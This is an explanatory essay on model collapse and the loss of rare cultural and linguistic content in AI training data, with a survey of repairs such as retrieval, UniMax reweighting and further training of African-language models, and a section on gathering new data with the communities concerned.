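People publish much of what models write, and developers collect training data from the same web. A gap in one model's output can therefore become a gap in the next model's training data. It can get there by three routes:

1. A developer trains a model on text that an earlier model wrote, often without knowing it.
2. People write their own texts but accept a model's suggestions for words and phrases.
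3. In a small language, a few users with translation software publish more pages than its speakers have written.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the web is machine-made. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 30% for 2025. The share may be higher for small languages. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in 2024 that machine translation makes up a large fraction of web text in the lower-resource languages that translation software covers.

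### Why rare items disappear first

Suppose a program learns the exact frequency of every item in a corpus, then writes a new corpus by drawing 1,000 items at random. An item with a share of q is missing from the new corpus with this probability:

P(missing) = (1 − q)^1000

An item that makes up 0.1% of a model's output has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of never appearing in a new corpus of 1,000 independently generated items. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on that corpus cannot produce it, and the item stays missing until somebody adds new data.

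The table repeats the process, with each new corpus replacing the one before.

| Original share | Missing after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 97% | 98% |

These losses come from chance alone, since the program does not favor common items. If a thousand cultures each began with 0.1% of the corpus, about 368 would vanish in the first round, and the other 632 would make up the whole corpus. The average share across all thousand would still be 0.1%, so the average output ratio would be 1 and would not show the loss.

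Rare items disappear faster when a model produces common items more often than they appear in its training data. In the earlier example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cut biriyani from 10% of answers to 2%. A second model trained on those answers and sampled at the same temperature would give biriyani in only 0.07% of its answers.

Real corpora are far larger than 1,000 items, and a subject that appears in 0.1% of a billion documents will not vanish by chance. Things that appear only a handful of times, such as the name of a village shrine, are at risk. Neural networks can produce words that were not in their training data, so a lost name might reappear by accident, but the facts about the shrine would not return with it.

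### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this kind of decline model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Besides chance in sampling, they say, errors can arise because a model is too simple to represent the data or because the training procedure fits it imperfectly.

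In the main language experiment, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters (small even at the time), on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on the original articles. When later generations had none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, it rose only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

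Later generations wrote more sentences to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also made errors that the first model would never have made, and their output lost rare but real things. In one example, the ninth generation answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits by tail colour. But the first model already wrote poorly, describing an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. The software also searched for the most likely continuations, which narrows the text at every generation.

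Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such experiments mostly discard old data, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained successive models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss on test stories rose. When they kept the originals and added each new batch, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset only partly explains this, because models trained on a growing collection of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

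They explain the difference with a simple linear model in which each generation adds some error to what it inherits. The table shows errors relative to the first model's, which is set to 1.

| Training data | Error added by generation i | Total after 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data replace the old | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
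| All data kept, including the originals | At most 1/i² | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. In the second row, the error keeps growing, but slowly.

Keeping the old data is a good answer to the prediction that models will become useless, but it is less reassuring about rare cultures, because changes in a small group barely affect average loss. In a test with pictures of faces, keeping the old data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The language experiment could not have revealed the disappearance of a culture, because its "real" data were simple English stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

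Keeping the original data also doesn't stop a group's share of the corpus from shrinking, though it slows the loss. Suppose a culture's share of each model's output is half its share of the training data, and each round adds as much text as the original corpus contained. After nine rounds, the culture has about 35% of its original share. If each round's output had replaced the corpus instead, it would have 0.2%.

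The word "collapse" covers several of these outcomes. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in the literature. A claim that collapse has or hasn't happened means little unless it specifies whether error grew, variety fell or rare items disappeared.

### Peterson's simulation of knowledge collapse

A person, unlike a model, can look for what is missing from the record. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members choose between learning from the full range of knowledge and from a cheaper AI source that omits the extremes. Peterson defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth seeking.

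The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavy tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people decide whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for one from its middle, or do neither. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past rewards to judge which source is worth paying for. Every ten rounds, a new generation treats the existing public knowledge as everything there is to know.

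Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Price of the AI source | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as the full source | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

His main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth. He reports 3.2 times for a 50% discount, but the distances in the table imply about 4.4.

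The simulation's numbers follow from its assumptions and include no observations of people. In the default version, the AI source omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40% of the curve. When it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, the tails thin but the problem doesn't keep getting worse. People also do better when they learn faster which source is more useful. The simulation can therefore help researchers decide what to measure, such as how much a model leaves out and whether its users notice, but it can't predict how much knowledge a society will lose.

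It also assumes that rare knowledge remains available to anyone willing to pay. That may be true of an archive, but knowledge that only a few elders have can disappear while everyone else uses the cheaper source.

### Indian and American writers with AI suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested the second route with people. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, all of whom had lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

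The study measured convergence by how similar in meaning Indian and American texts on the same topic were, and by how often a classifier trained on the texts correctly identified the writer's country.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

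The last figure is close to what guessing would achieve, since answering "Indian" every time would be right for 55% of the emails written with AI. Those emails rarely mention dishes or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed style as well as subject matter. Correcting grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Random assignment makes it likely that the suggestions caused the convergence. The statistics make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent when all of them came from 118 people. Some convergence was also almost inevitable, because the same model, GPT-4o, supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

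The evidence that Indians' writing moved towards American writing is weaker. Texts that Indians wrote with AI were more like unaided American texts (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations), but texts that Americans wrote with AI were also more like unaided Indian ones (0.12). Both effects are small, and the Indians' writing may have moved further simply because they accepted more suggestions.

The model defaulted to Western suggestions, with pizza or sushi always first for food and Christmas always first for festivals. No Indian chose sushi when writing without AI, but it appeared in three of the 36 food essays Indians wrote with AI. The share of Indians who wrote about Christmas barely differed, at 12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it, so most people ignored suggestions that didn't suit them. Their descriptions of their own festivals changed more. Diwali essays written without AI often described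 worship and specific rituals, while those written with it tended to focus on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

If people publish such essays, a later corpus will contain writing by Indian authors that describes Diwali in GPT-4o's phrases. A count by author or country would show no loss. However, the study didn't train a model on the essays.

### The argument that small languages are most exposed

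Two position papers published at major conferences in July 2026 argue that collapse will harm some languages and communities more than others. Both combine experiments with untested predictions.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) is mainly about losses within languages. Its strongest evidence comes from earlier translation experiments by Vanmassenhove and her colleagues. English "president" can be *président* or *présidente* in French, but the systems they tested chose the masculine disproportionately often. The feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared from the output. Speakers need that word however rare it is, so a system that treats rare forms as less valuable will damage the grammar.

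French has plenty of text, so the experiment doesn't show that small languages suffer more. Vanmassenhove infers that they do because they make up a small share of the web and often have many rare word forms. She presents her position as a criticism of the current course of AI rather than a law, and accepts that engineers might see the same flattening as useful standardisation.

She also identifies an error in how researchers measure variety. They often compare one machine-written text with one human text, and the machine-written one may use more varied words. The loss of variety appears only when many texts are compared. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, for example, AI suggestions increased the variety of words within individual Indian essays but made the essays more like one another.

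In a broader argument about communities that lack data, money or computing power, Jarvis and colleagues expect machine-made text to grow roughly with the number of people who use AI, whereas the amount of human-written text depends on a community's resources. Suppose one language has a million human-written pages and another has a thousand, and users of each publish a thousand machine-made pages. Machine text is then about 0.1% of the first language's pages and 50% of the second's.

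Whether this happens depends on how people behave. If a model writes a language badly, speakers of that language may use the model in English instead, which would add no synthetic text in their own language. Jarvis and colleagues also acknowledge that if every language had the same proportion of machine text, the large languages might suffer more at first. In their account, communities face a dilemma, since publishing machine-made text could keep a language visible in shared corpora but also contaminate its record.

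Synthetic text could also make repair harder. In a theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues borrow, cutting the test loss to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. A community that can't afford more human-written text could be unable to make up the difference. The calculation assumes a certain quality for the synthetic text, and they concede that it may be pessimistic.

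Jarvis and colleagues ran only one experiment, a small one with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained mostly on English. They measured how well it predicted sentences in several languages, then added sentences that it had generated. The scores for all the languages shifted and began to overlap, which they interpret as homogenisation, though they call the result preliminary. But a model usually predicts its own sentences well, so adding them would shift the scores even if no later model had learned from them. The scores for Swedish and Polish shifted most, and Polish has the tenth-largest collection in Burchell and colleagues' corpus.

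Schaeffer and colleagues have suggested that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that this assumes abundant real data, which many languages lack. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish that collapse has begun in those languages. Jarvis and colleagues note that most experiments have used theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or languages with plenty of text.

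Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one, offers a more optimistic view. In human experiments, an invented language can become more regular and easier to learn as it passes from person to person. It can also lose distinctions unless the learners need them to communicate, and training a model to predict text doesn't impose that requirement.

### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

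Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and in a small language it may be one of the few sources that developers can find. People who don't speak the language can use translation software to add articles that look complete, and a small edition may have no editor able to correct them.

In 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

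The edition's failure is weak evidence about the health of Greenlandic. Greenland has had a newspaper in the language since 1861, when the island was a Danish colony. A developer who used the encyclopedia as a sample of written Greenlandic would have missed most of Greenlanders' own writing and collected text they did not write.

Other editions have similar problems. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, though the share of words may differ. English Wikipedia has also had to deal with machine-made articles, and in March 2026 it banned the use of language models to write articles, except for translation and for copyediting one's own work. The Greenlandic edition did not have the editors to enforce such a rule.

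Bad translation adds invented words and broken grammar, which a later model may learn as if they were part of the language, whereas the harm in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment was the loss of rare items. Language-identification software is a weak defence because it can accept a meaningless sentence made of real Greenlandic word parts. Deleting the articles from Wikipedia doesn't remove them from corpora that developers have already built.

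Nobody appears to have measured how much these pages have damaged any particular model. They probably do some damage where they make up much of a language's corpus, but a model's poor Greenlandic could also result from having too little text of any kind. To separate the two causes, researchers could train one model on all available Greenlandic text and another on the same text without the machine-made pages, then have Greenlanders grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A third model, trained with those pages replaced by an equal amount of newspaper text, would show how much of the difference comes from quality rather than quantity.

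## Repairing a model with the data that exists

A model that handles Swahili well but knows little about Tanzania needs a different repair from one that cannot follow a request in Swahili. The table lists five repairs, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Reweighting costs almost nothing extra, but only if the developer is about to train a model anyway.

| Repair | When it fits | How failure shows |
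|---|---|---|
| Supplying documents at answer time | The model handles the language but gets particular facts wrong | Wrong answers even with the right document in the prompt |
| Reweighting the training data | The language has a fair amount of text that natural sampling would mostly skip | Loss rises on text the model has not seen |
| Further training | The model handles the language badly, and text exists | Scores fall in English or in other languages |
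| Adding translated text | The existing text covers too few subjects | Fluent Hausa about American schools and food |
| Training from scratch | The language needs its own tokeniser, and text is plentiful | Good predictions of text but poor answers |

### Supplying documents at answer time

In this method, usually called retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same. A farm advice service in Rwanda could load its Kinyarwanda leaflets in an afternoon and replace a leaflet the day its advice changes.

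Retrieval suits facts that somebody has written down, such as a clinic's opening hours, a local law or the history of a town. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made a model's accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training data. It should also help with facts that large models store but fail to recall. But improvement isn't guaranteed. On the new BLEnD questions, GPT-5.2 with relevant documents did no better than the older GPT-4.1, though strict scoring may hide part of any benefit.

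A tester can check whether supplying documents is enough by asking the model each question three times: with no passage, with the right passage chosen by a person, and with whatever the search software finds. If the model answers correctly only with the hand-picked passage, the problem is the search software, which also learns from text and so can be weak in the same languages as the model. If the answer is wrong even with the right passage, the model cannot use the language well enough, and more documents won't help.

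Retrieved passages also make every question more expensive, especially in languages such as Amharic, whose words tokenisers split into many pieces. Retrieval does little to correct a model's defaults, such as an American setting when the user hasn't named a country, because nothing in the question prompts a search for material about other countries.

### Reweighting the languages

A developer who upsamples rare languages needs a rule for how far to go. The usual rule raises each language's share of the data, p, to a power α between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

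sampling share = p^α ÷ Σ p^α

If one language has 1% of the text and another has 99%, raising each share to the power α = 0.3 gives 0.251 and 0.997. The rare language's new share is 0.251 ÷ 1.248, or about 20%, so its text is sampled about twenty times as often as it would be at its original share.

| α | Share of the 1% language |
|---|---|
| 1 (natural shares) | 1% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
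| 0.3 | 20.1% |
| 0 (equal shares) | 50% |

Engineers often state the rule as a temperature, equal to 1/α. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a model's answers, but here the developer applies it to languages before training. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several older multilingual models, with α ranging from 0.7 down to 0.3.

Developers also need to build the tokeniser's vocabulary from the reweighted text. If they build it from text in its natural proportions, the rare language still gets few tokens of its own. Chung and colleagues therefore built a separate vocabulary for each sampling rule they tested.

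Upsampling a language repeats whatever text is labelled as that language, including mistakes. In one version of the public corpus mC4, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. A developer should have speakers of the language check a sample of the data before upsampling it.

### Why repetition stops helping

Repeating a text twenty times helps a model less than training it on twenty times as much text. In the early passes, the model learns patterns that also occur in other Yoruba writing. Later it increasingly memorises the sentences themselves. Its loss on those sentences keeps falling, while its loss on unseen Yoruba text levels off and then rises. A developer can detect this overfitting by setting some text aside before training and measuring the model's loss on it.

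In mC4, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, the smallest language in the corpus. Sampling with an α of 0.3 reduces that ratio to about 31. Chung and colleagues calculate that in a training run of a trillion tokens, this setting repeats the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times.

In one experiment, researchers trained models of three sizes and tracked their loss on unseen Yoruba text. When languages were sampled in proportion to their available text, the loss stayed high, and larger models barely reduced it. Lowering the sampling exponent α to 0.3 gave Yoruba a larger share of the training data. At that setting, the smallest model showed no clear overfitting at first, the middle one overfitted a little, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, overfitted a great deal. The smallest model also overfitted when it was trained for longer. A setting that looks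 safe in a small trial can therefore fail in the full-sized model.

Repeating a language's few texts may also harm the model's performance in other languages. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times did as much harm as halving the model's size. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise private details, which is a particular risk when a language's few web pages come from a small community.

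### How UniMax limits repetition

UniMax divides a fixed training budget as evenly as it can, without passing through any language's text more than N times:

1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
3. If that share would take the smallest remaining language past N passes, give it exactly N passes. Otherwise give it the equal share.
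4. Subtract what it received and move on to the next language.

The table applies three rules to four invented languages, with a budget of one billion tokens and a limit of four passes.

| Text available | Natural shares | α = 0.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 0.9 million | 67 million | 40 million |
| 100 million | 9 million | 134 million | 320 million |
| 1 billion | 90 million | 267 million | 320 million |
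| 10 billion | 900 million | 532 million | 320 million |

With α at 0.3, training makes almost seven passes over the smallest collection but only 1.3 over the second-smallest. UniMax caps the smallest at four passes and gives the second-smallest much more of the training budget.

On TyDi QA, a test with questions written by native speakers, UniMax had the highest average score at every model size. English made up 47.7% of the training with natural shares and 1% with UniMax, yet the largest model scored only about 1% better in English with natural shares. UniMax's advantage over α = 0.3 could be slight, though, and in a longer run the scores were 83.1 and 82.8.

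The best number of passes is uncertain. In a small comparison, Chung and colleagues got scores of 82.2 with no repeats, 81.5 with up to five passes and 81.8 with up to ten. Later projects for African languages have settled on about four, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that that many passes did no discernible harm.

UniMax also weights languages equally, regardless of how many people speak them. Given enough text in both, it would train a model on as much Icelandic as Hindi, which has well over a thousand times as many speakers. Chung and colleagues raise the possibility of weighting by number of speakers but leave it to later work.

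### Further training for African languages

Developers rarely need to train a new model from scratch to use these rules. They can continue pretraining an existing open model on a new mix of text. The usual danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites earlier abilities. Developers usually guard against this with replay, which means keeping some of the old kind of data in the mix.

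In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) continued training Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ten billion tokens. One version used only WURA, which covers 16 African languages as well as English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. The others replaced 40% of the WURA text with educational or mathematical web pages in English, a form of replay intended to prevent forgetting. They sampled WURA using UniMax, with a limit of four passes. Each run took 355 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $1,100 to rent at $3 an hour.

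| | Llama 3.1 | WURA only | With educational pages | With maths pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, African languages | 30.0 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 33.0 |
| Exam questions, English | 61.4 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Maths, African languages | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Maths, English | 16.0 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 15.2 |

English scores did not fall on the exam questions. They did fall in maths, but the maths pages prevented most of the loss. The averages for African languages are still low, since guessing would score 25% on the exam questions. They also combine languages that were in the training data with languages that were not. With the educational pages, the average for the 11 tested languages in the training data rose from 30.6% to 36.6%. The average for the other five, which include Wolof and Twi, rose from 28.8% to 29.4%.

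Buzaaba and colleagues also tried a smaller model with and without UniMax. The results differed by less than a point, but all were close to chance, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against UniMax.

The developers of *AfriqueLLM* trained several open models on about 26 billion tokens. The mix contained text in 20 African languages, about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, computer code, mathematics and some machine-translated text. They set UniMax to allow up to five passes, though their token counts correspond to about four. These are average scores before and after training:

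| Base model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 68.1 → 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 76.9 → 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 78.1 → 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 83.4 → 79.9 |

The gains are large, and the adapted Qwen 3 14B outscored Google's Gemma 3 27B (60.7), which is nearly twice its size. But there were also losses in English, despite the billion tokens of replay, and French scores fell in all of these models.

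An average over seven tasks can still hide uneven gains. About three-quarters of Gemma 3 12B's gain came from translation, where its score rose from 44.1 to 65.0, while its score on exam questions only moved from 48.8 to 49.5. Qwen 3 14B improved more broadly, rising from 39.7 to 52.2 on exam questions and from 16.6 to 45.0 on maths. *AfriqueLLM* attributes this to Qwen's strong general ability. Qwen had plausibly already learned much of the material in English or Chinese and could use it once it was able to process the questions in Hausa.

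Training Gemma 3 12B on text in the African languages alone, without the code, maths and translated text, greatly improved its translation but made it slightly worse at exam questions and maths.

Training Qwen 3.5 4B on the first 20 languages left its average score in five others (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof) at about 32. When the researchers added 30 languages to the mix, including these five, that average rose to 48.6, with no overall loss in the first 20. Training on neighbouring languages therefore can't be relied on to improve a model's performance in a language left out of the mix, although two larger Qwen models did gain three or four points in such languages.

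All of these languages have far more text than most. Setswana, the smallest of the original 20, supplied 92 million tokens, while most languages in the AfirkaLLM pool have fewer than one million. Data Science for Social Impact included a "temper lever" in its training experiment to even out the imbalance between languages, but even with four passes over its text, a language with a million tokens could supply at most 0.016% of a 25-billion-token run.

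Further training is also not always worthwhile. The leading commercial models already come close to their English scores in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. Adapting an open model makes most sense for people who need to run the model themselves, or whose language the leading models handle badly. Adaptation normally leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so each word still costs extra to process. The *AfriqueLLM* models have had only pretraining, so a developer who wants an assistant must still supply examples of good answers, which are scarce in African languages.

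### Translated and synthetic text

When a language has too little text on a subject, developers can use another model to translate existing text or write new text. To test what translation adds, Buzaaba and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 130 million tokens of English educational pages into 190 million tokens of Swahili. They then trained Llama 3.1 for a billion tokens on four mixes of data.

| Training mix | Exam questions in Swahili |
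|---|---|
| Swahili text from WURA | 41.0 |
| 60% WURA, 40% educational pages in English | 42.6 |
| 60% WURA, 40% the same kind of pages in Swahili | 46.0 |
| Translated pages only | 43.8 |

Buzaaba and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages matters more than whether they are in English, and that the existing Swahili text is of lower quality. The ranking supports these conclusions, but the scores differ in steps of 0.2, which implies a test of 500 questions. The gap between 42.6 and 46.0 would then be 17 questions, and a second run might shrink it.

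The test also favours this kind of text. The exam questions were translated from English, and Buzaaba and colleagues acknowledge that some subjects lean towards Western and American knowledge. A model trained on American educational pages in Swahili should do better on American exam questions in Swahili, but its score does not show whether it has learned anything about Tanzania.

*AfriqueLLM* used GPT-4.1 to translate English web pages on ten subjects, including food, history and politics, into 17 African languages. Machine translation keeps a page's subject, so an English recipe for pumpkin pie becomes a Hausa recipe for pumpkin pie. A model trained on enough such pages could write excellent Hausa about Thanksgiving but have learned little about the food of Kano. The repair would still look successful if judged by the number of Hausa tokens in the training data.

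The paper reports consistent improvements from the translated text, but its own comparison is less clear. For Gemma 3 4B, adding the text to the code and maths data raised the translation score by 0.9 points and the maths score by 0.1, while scores on the other two tests fell slightly. The translated text made up only about 1% of the mix, so a small effect is to be expected. Among the 12-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the mix with translated documents scored 30.9 in maths, against 27.8 for one whose mix had pairs of matching sentences from the web. The paper suggests that noise in the pairs harms larger models.

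Developers could reduce the cultural problem by translating local newspapers, such as Senegalese ones from French into Wolof or Nigerian ones from English into Hausa, where the publishers allow it. The translations would at least be about the right country. They would still contain the translation model's mistakes, and the approach fails for languages that no model can translate well. Developers should label machine-made text so that nobody later mistakes it for human writing.

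### Training from scratch

Training a model from scratch gives a developer control over the tokeniser, the data and the licence, but the new model lacks what an existing one has learned from other languages. Longpre and colleagues found that adapting a multilingual model is usually better for a rare language.

Vambo AI, a South African startup, released a model of this kind, MORENA, in 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters and covers English, French and 12 African languages, including Shona, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. The company says MORENA outperforms a Google model eight times its size on "African text modeling" (allAfrica, *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages*, 2026). *Africa's AI moment has arrived* (Udinmwen, 2026) also lists models from Meta and Alibaba among those it beat.

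Text modelling normally means predicting the next token in text the model has not seen. A good result is evidence that MORENA has learned the spelling, grammar and common phrases of its languages efficiently. This is useful in a model small enough to run on cheap hardware. Its tokeniser also splits African words into fewer pieces, which further reduces the computation needed.

The comparison does not show that MORENA answers questions better than Google's model. In a Shona news report, most tokens belong to ordinary words and word endings, and only a few carry the names and facts, so a model can predict the text well overall while getting the facts wrong. The comparison is also fair only if loss is measured per character or per byte, because different tokenisers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. And MORENA, the smaller model, had an advantage if the test text came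 from the same websites as its training data.

An earlier African model's results are a reason for caution. *InkubaLM* (Shikwambane, 2024) describes a model with 0.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens, 1.9 billion of them in five African languages. In Buzaaba and colleagues' tests, InkubaLM averaged 24.8% on the exam questions, no better than guessing. MORENA is nearly four times as large and may do better. *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that the model's weights are open, so outside researchers can test it. The fairest test would be to train the larger Google model further on the same African text, then give both models the same questions.

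Vambo AI also calls MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch. *Aura-2B*, a model for 37 African languages, has 1.8 billion parameters and was also trained from scratch, so the claim depends on release dates or on what counts as an African model. Size matters less to users than performance after fine-tuning, which Vambo AI recommends for MORENA.

### Checking the repair

The tester should run the same tests with the same prompts before and after the repair, and at least some questions should come from native speakers. Six of the seven tasks in the *AfriqueLLM* evaluation use material that translators produced from English. The seventh uses sentences by native speakers, and the models improved on it too, but it measures only whether a model recognises what a user wants. Neither *AfriqueLLM* nor *Lugha-Llama* tested what the models know about African cultures.

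Fluency and cultural knowledge need separate scores. The table gives invented results for a model that a developer has trained further on Wolof.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General, in French | 80% | 79% |
| General, in Wolof | 40% | 68% |
| About Senegal, in French | 55% | 55% |
| About Senegal, in Wolof | 28% | 47% |

The higher Senegal score in the last row probably comes from the model's improved Wolof rather than from new information about Senegal. The Wolof score on Senegal was 70% of the general Wolof score before the repair and 69% after it, and the Senegal score in French did not change. Documents about Senegal would help the model more than another round of general Wolof text.

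Repairing a model for one language can make it worse for speakers of others. Speakers of other small languages are at greater risk than speakers of English and French, which are the obvious languages to retest, because few people test the smaller ones. When Buzaaba and colleagues trained a model on WURA alone, its Twi score on AfriQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 9.9 to 6.9, while its average over nine languages rose from 20.1 to 34.2. Testers should also compare regions and dialects within the repaired language, since new text from one city's newspapers may shift the model's output towards that city's usage.

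With 500 questions and a score near 50%, chance alone can move the result by about four points in either direction, so small changes should be checked again. If the complaint concerned a model's defaults, such as using Western names in Arabic stories, the tester should also repeat the test for those defaults, because a higher exam score doesn't show that they have changed.

### What was never recorded

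Reweighting can also change the balance within a language, but only as far as the text allows. About 96% of Fon documents come from religious and biblical sites. If a developer uses each of those once and every other document four times, the other documents still make up only 14% of the Fon training data, assuming documents of equal length. To reach half, the developer would have to use the other documents 24 times each or discard most of the religious ones, which would leave very little Fon.

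For a language with no text, p is 0, and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0, so reweighting cannot supply what was never recorded. There are also no documents to retrieve, and a translation contains only what somebody wrote in another language.

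## Gathering new data with the communities concerned

Knowledge that nobody has recorded can reach a model only if the people who hold it agree to write or record something new. Before designing an app or setting a target for hours of recordings, a project team should ask them whether they want their language or knowledge in a model at all.

### Whether to collect at all

The linguist Steven Bird spent years building tools to record endangered languages before he came to oppose collecting data by default. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he argues that treating a language as data sidelines the people who have authority over it. He also finds little evidence that 25 years of documentation have played a significant role in saving languages, whose survival depends largely on whether parents pass them on. When he asked two friends in northern Australia about their hopes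 for their language, they talked about knowledge and children instead.

Schwartz (2022), in *Primum Non Nocere*, proposes four obligations for researchers who work with Indigenous languages: to learn the history of colonisation, to do work that the community itself considers useful, to answer to its governing bodies much as they would to a funding agency, and to do no harm. Schwartz writes that "it is better to not engage" if researchers can't avoid doing harm.

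These obligations are easier to apply where a community has a body that can refuse a project. The Alaskan village of Gambell, where Schwartz has worked, has elected councils that can do so, but Hausa has more than 90 million speakers and no council that could refuse on behalf of them all. Bird warns that people disagree even in a small community, and that an outsider can side with one faction without realising it.

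Other researchers stress the harm of being left out. Semafor reports that Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, told the BBC that a whole group risks being left behind if technology doesn't reflect its languages. In *A New Age Indigenous Instrument*, Tapu and Fa‘agau (2023) argue that outsiders control almost all data about Indigenous people, which often makes Indigenous people invisible or reduces them to stereotypes. If so, more data will help only when Indigenous people have more control over it.

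Missing data harms speakers of some languages more than others. Semafor cites a finding that ChatGPT recognised only 10% to 20% of requests in Hausa. That is no longer true of the leading models, whose test scores in Hausa are now fairly close to their scores in English. Speakers of languages with almost no text, and people who need a voice service, still have more to gain from new data.

The two sides partly have different languages in mind. In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird (2024) separates about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and formal schooling, from some 6,500 that people mainly speak rather than write. Speakers of these 6,500 usually deal with outsiders in a contact language, such as a local variety of English. Bird would build speech recognition and translation for contact languages and leave the rest to projects that communities shape themselves. This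 approach would still allow most of the African work, much of which concerns large or official languages. But it offers little to an elderly person who never learned the contact language, so developers can't assume that speakers of small languages don't want a voice service.

### Masakhane and African Next Voices

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers whose name means "we build together" in Zulu, began in 2019. In 2020, Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues reported that its members, some without formal training in the field, had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. The people who chose the languages and judged the translations often spoke those languages.

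African Next Voices applies a similar idea to speech on a much larger scale. African universities and organisations recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Africanews (2025) reports a Gates Foundation grant of $2.2 million. Spread over all the recordings, the grant comes to about $240 an hour, but Meta also contributed, so the full cost was probably higher.

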